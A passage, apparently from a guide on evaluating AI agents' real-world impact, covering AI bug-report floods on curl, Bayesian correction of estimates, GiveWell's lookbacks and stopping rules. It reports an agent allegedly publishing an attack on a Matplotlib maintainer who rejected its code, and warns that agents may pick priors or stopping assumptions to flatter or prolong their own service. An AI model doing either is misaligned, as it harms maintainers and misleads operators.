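Even a helpful scan can therefore take up a lot of maintainers' time. In November an Anthropic service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, after one of curl's maintainers had enrolled the project. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. At Robinson's two to eight hours per report, checking all 45 would take 90 to 360 hours. Stenberg adds that someone else would probably have found the same flaws, so the service's main impact may have been to reveal them sooner.

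The person who runs the scan sees almost none of this cost. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, a security company, in which a scan cost $315 in computing and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

An agent can use a simple test before it submits anything. If a review costs the maintainer r hours and an accepted contribution saves b hours, the submission helps the maintainer on average only if

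chance of acceptance > r ÷ b.

A contribution that takes 30 minutes to review and saves five hours if accepted is worth submitting only if its chance of acceptance is above 10%. The agent should estimate that chance from its past submissions to similar projects, including those that received no answer.

Giving maintainers their own AI tools has not removed the problem. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Maintainers handled contributions from people faster, but they received more submissions, took longer to review those from bots, and had a larger total burden.

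Senders can do more to reduce the work of reviewing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience and found that most did not object to AI authorship as such. They wanted a limited change, a reason that fit the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterward. All of these move work from the reviewer back to the sender. Curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests, a sensible limit for an agent even where no project requires it.

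### Why the best-looking result is usually too high

Suppose an operator tests ten services that each raise completions by exactly 2 points, and measures each with the same standard error as the lottery. Chance will make some look better than others, and the best of the ten will show an effect of about 9.5 points on average. An operator who expands that service expecting 9.5 points will be disappointed, because its true effect is only 2. This error is called the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even if every estimate is unbiased.

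The correction is to combine the estimate with a prior, which is what the operator had reason to expect before seeing the result. Suppose earlier trials of similar services suggest an average effect of 2 points, and that true effects vary around this average with a standard deviation of 3. Each figure then gets a weight equal to one divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation or standard error:

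corrected effect = (2 ÷ 3² + 8 ÷ 4.9²) ÷ (1 ÷ 3² + 1 ÷ 4.9²) = 3.6 points.

The prior gets 73% of the weight because the lottery was small. An effect of 3.6 points means about 7 extra completions among the 200 people served, at about $55 per extra completion. The estimate still has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the 95% range runs from about −1.4 to 8.7 points.

If every estimate has the same error and the same prior, the correction doesn't change which service ranks first, but it can change whether that service is worth its cost. When the errors differ, the ranking can change too. A second service with an estimated effect of 5 points and a standard error of 1.5 would have a corrected effect of 4.4, which is higher than the lottery's 3.6.

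The result depends heavily on how widely the operator thinks true effects vary:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Corrected effect | Extra completions | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.2 points | 4 | $89 |
| 3 points | 3.6 points | 7 | $55 |
| 10 points | 6.8 points | 14 | $29 |

An agent that picks its prior after the lottery can therefore make its service look cheap or expensive. The operator should set the prior before the lottery and store it with the registered plan.

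### GiveWell's argument and the replies

The best-known argument for this correction in charity is GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He criticized donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and gave to whichever charity came out highest. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging 5. One beer-rating site adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. The restaurant with 200 reviews would score 4.70 under that rule, and the one with three would score 3.97.

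Karnofsky also used the formula to show that a bigger claim can deserve less weight. Take a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate X so rough that its standard error is also X. The corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so a claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. An agent that says its plan might help a million people should therefore explain how it estimated that number.

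The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that donors should adjust rough estimates. But he thought Karnofsky had confused maximizing expected value, which is reasonable, with calculating it badly. Ord also objected that the formula assumes effects follow a bell curve, or its logarithmic version, when not all do. This matters most for long shots, because if enormous successes are more common than a bell curve implies, donors who use the formula will dismiss some real ones along with the exaggerations.

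Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the spread of the prior matters. Barry took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved and assumed it described one of the best 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of only 10, the figure is $260.

Karnofsky concluded that people usually can't put a sensible prior into numbers, and that an openly stated intuition is often better than a formula that omits most of what they know. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for GiveWell and now runs Anthropic, warned that writing down probabilities can make people forget the uncertainty behind them. A third commenter replied that charities may differ by many orders of magnitude, and that people relying on intuition are bad at noticing such differences.

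Karnofsky may be right about people, but an agent should still write the numbers down. Its operator can then ask why the prior is 2 points and not 5, which would be impossible if the prior were only an intuition inside the model. Published figures used to set a prior also need checking. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes serious flaws the organization had found in a well-known set of cost-effectiveness figures for aid programs.

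### A forecast that was too low

Some estimates turn out to be too low, so an evaluator should not simply cut every one. New Incentives is a charity that pays parents in northern Nigeria to have their children vaccinated. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* estimates that an initial $17 million grant to the charity prevented about 7,900 deaths, whereas GiveWell had forecast 4,300. In the three original states, the program's estimated cost-effectiveness rose from about 11 times GiveWell's benchmark to about 25 times.

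The main reason was that enrolling a child cost about $20, not the $40 GiveWell had expected. GiveWell attributes the lower cost to the program's larger scale, the charity's efforts to save money, and a fall in the Nigerian currency, but had not worked out how much each contributed. A forecaster needs that breakdown because savings from scale may recur in the next program, whereas a devaluation is mostly luck.

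By contrast, GiveWell's other early lookback lowered its estimate of the deaths prevented by a grant for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria, from the 2,200 it had expected to 450. New data suggested that fewer children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had thought, and that more of them would have received supplements without the grant. Both lookbacks use models to estimate deaths prevented, so any mistake shared by the old and new models remains in the revised estimates.

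Lookbacks can contain new mistakes. Twelve days after publishing these two, GiveWell discovered that it had underestimated the number of deaths prevented by all its New Incentives funding, then $120 million. It raised the estimate from about 27,000 to about 45,000 and explained the error on the same page.

### Keeping a forecast record

An agent can keep the same kind of record for every project. Before acting, it writes down the effect it expects. Afterward, someone else adds the measured effect and its standard error. Here is an invented record of five earlier attempts to help people finish applications, each measured with a standard error of 2.5 points:

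| Project | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Translated forms | 6 | −1 | −7 |
| Document checklist | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Weekend help | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Video guide | 7 | 1 | −6 |
| **Average** | **7** | **3** | **−4** |

The agent's forecasts were 4 points too high on average, so the operator should use 3 points as the mean of the prior for the next project of this kind, however confident the agent is. Measurement error makes the results vary more than the true effects do. To estimate the spread of the true effects, the operator subtracts the error variance from the variance of the results: 10 − 2.5² = 3.75, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Five projects are too few to estimate either the mean or the spread precisely, so the operator should use a somewhat wider prior at first.

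One large miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting. The lottery's result was 6 points above the prior's mean, but with a prior that wide and a measurement that rough, the two would typically differ by 5.7 points (√(3² + 4.9²)). For the same service next month, the new prior is the corrected estimate of 3.6 points, with its standard deviation of 2.6.

The record has to include every project, even the ones the agent abandoned, or the average result will be too high. The forecast and the result should also come from different methods where possible, which they did not for the chlorine dispensers.

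### Harms behind a net figure

In 2024 the philosopher Leif Wenar published a widely discussed attack on effective altruism in *WIRED*. He argued that charity evaluators publicize the lives their recommended programs save and say far too little about the people those programs hurt. He thinks aid does some good, but that nobody who works in it should claim to do nothing but improve poor people's lives.

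Defenders of the charities replied that a list of harms doesn't show that a program does more harm than good. They also argued that describing the harms without comparing them with the benefits would discourage donations, and that more people would die as a result. GiveWell does discuss possible harms in its reviews of charities.

The defenders have the better argument about whether to fund a program, because that decision requires comparing benefits and harms. But Wenar's point about reporting still holds. A program that prevents 100 deaths and causes two has a net effect of 98 deaths prevented, but the two people who die are not among those it saved, and they may never have agreed to the risk. Data on participants can also miss harm to other people. If cash payments at a clinic attract robbers who injure a guard, a survey of vaccinated children won't include him.

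Agents can hurt bystanders in ways that a count of lost hours would miss. Axios reports that an agent allegedly published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, after he rejected its contribution. The attack accused him of "ego and insecurity", and the agent apologized the next day.

An operator should report harms separately and look for them outside the group the agent meant to help. Finding none in a small sample proves little. If an auditor interviews 30 randomly chosen people and none was harmed, the true rate of harm could still be almost 10%.

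### Stopping or collecting more data

Suppose a local nonprofit can produce one extra completion for every $50 it receives. The agent looks twice as cost-effective as the nonprofit on the raw estimate of $25, but slightly less cost-effective on the corrected estimate of $55. The agent costs $2 per person served, so it has to raise the completion rate by 4 points to match the nonprofit, and there is about a 44% chance that it does.

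The decision is close, and the operator could make it better by running two more monthly lotteries. A rule such as "stop if the corrected cost is above $50" would instead end the service now, as would a rule that required a statistically significant result.

The corrected estimate would rise above 4 points only if the two new lotteries showed an average effect of at least 4.7. There is about a 40% chance of that, and the corrected estimate would then exceed 4 points by about 1.1 on average. If the agent went on to serve another 2,000 people, that would mean 22 more completions than the nonprofit could produce with the same money. At $50 each, they are worth $1,100, so a 40% chance of them is worth $440. Meanwhile, the agent would serve 400 people slightly less efficiently than the nonprofit, at a loss of about $70. The extra lotteries are therefore worth running if measuring their results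 costs less than about $370.

If only 200 people remained to be served after the lotteries, the information would be worth $44 and the operator should stop.

Stopping rules are still necessary because an agent that wants to continue can always appear to justify another month of data collection by assuming more future users or a wider prior. The operator should decide now to run two more lotteries and then end the service unless the corrected effect is at least 4 points. Evidence of serious harm should end the service sooner.

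Changing the service may be better than either choice. Most of the $400 monthly cost is staff time. If the operator could cut that time from nine hours to five without reducing the effect, the cost would fall to $280 and each extra completion would cost about $39. The operator can test whether the effect holds by randomly assigning some of the people served to the version with less staff help.

Stopping can also do harm. When new estimates for the vitamin A program came in low, the charity left two Nigerian states soon after it started work there. GiveWell thinks the quick exit may have strained relations with the state governments, and that having no plan to hand over the work may have contributed to a later fall in the number of children who received supplements. Evidence Action, by contrast, is closing its dispensers in Malawi over two years. An agent that stops should at least finish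 the applications it has begun and tell everyone on the waiting list where else to get help.

### When to skip the evaluation

An evaluation is worth doing only if the result could change a later decision. GiveWell chose its first lookbacks partly because the findings could inform upcoming grants, and because the grants under review were large or otherwise important. An agent that corrects a wrong phone number on a charity's website, with the charity's permission, should check that the new number works and move on, because an hour of staff time spent estimating the impact would be more work than the correction itself.

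One unwanted email does little damage, but an agent with a policy of sending them might send 10,000. The operator should therefore estimate how many times the agent is likely to repeat an action, and evaluate a sample if the number is large. Some actions, such as advising someone about stopping a medicine, are too risky to try first and evaluate later, however small they seem.

### A one-page impact report

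For the benefits lottery, the agent's operator could publish the following. The checks and costs are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Run two more monthly lotteries, then stop unless the corrected effect is at least 4 points |
| People | 400 eligible applicants who asked for help. A random draw chose 200 to go first. |
| Outcome | Completed an application by the end of the month |
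| Result | 92 of the 200 people served (46%), and 76 of the 200 people waiting (38%) |
| Measured effect | 16 extra completions (95% interval: 3 fewer to 35 more) |
| Corrected effect | 7 extra completions (95% range: 3 fewer to 17 more), with a prior of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3 |
| Cost | $400, including $90 of county caseworkers' time but not the evaluation |
| Cost per extra completion | $55 (or $25 without the correction) |
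| Checks | The county's database contains all 168 applications. An outside auditor phoned 30 applicants from each group and found no false applications. |
| Harms | The auditor found none among the 30 people served. The true rate could be almost 10%. |

**What we don't know**

- Whether the extra applicants will receive a benefit. The county has not yet decided their cases.
- Whether the agent caused extra applications or only earlier ones. The people waiting will get help next month, so the comparison ends there.
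- Whether the people served passed the agent's advice on to people who were waiting. If they did, the true effect is larger.
- Whether other applicants waited longer because caseworkers spent three hours answering the agent.
- Whether the service would work equally well in another county or with a different model.
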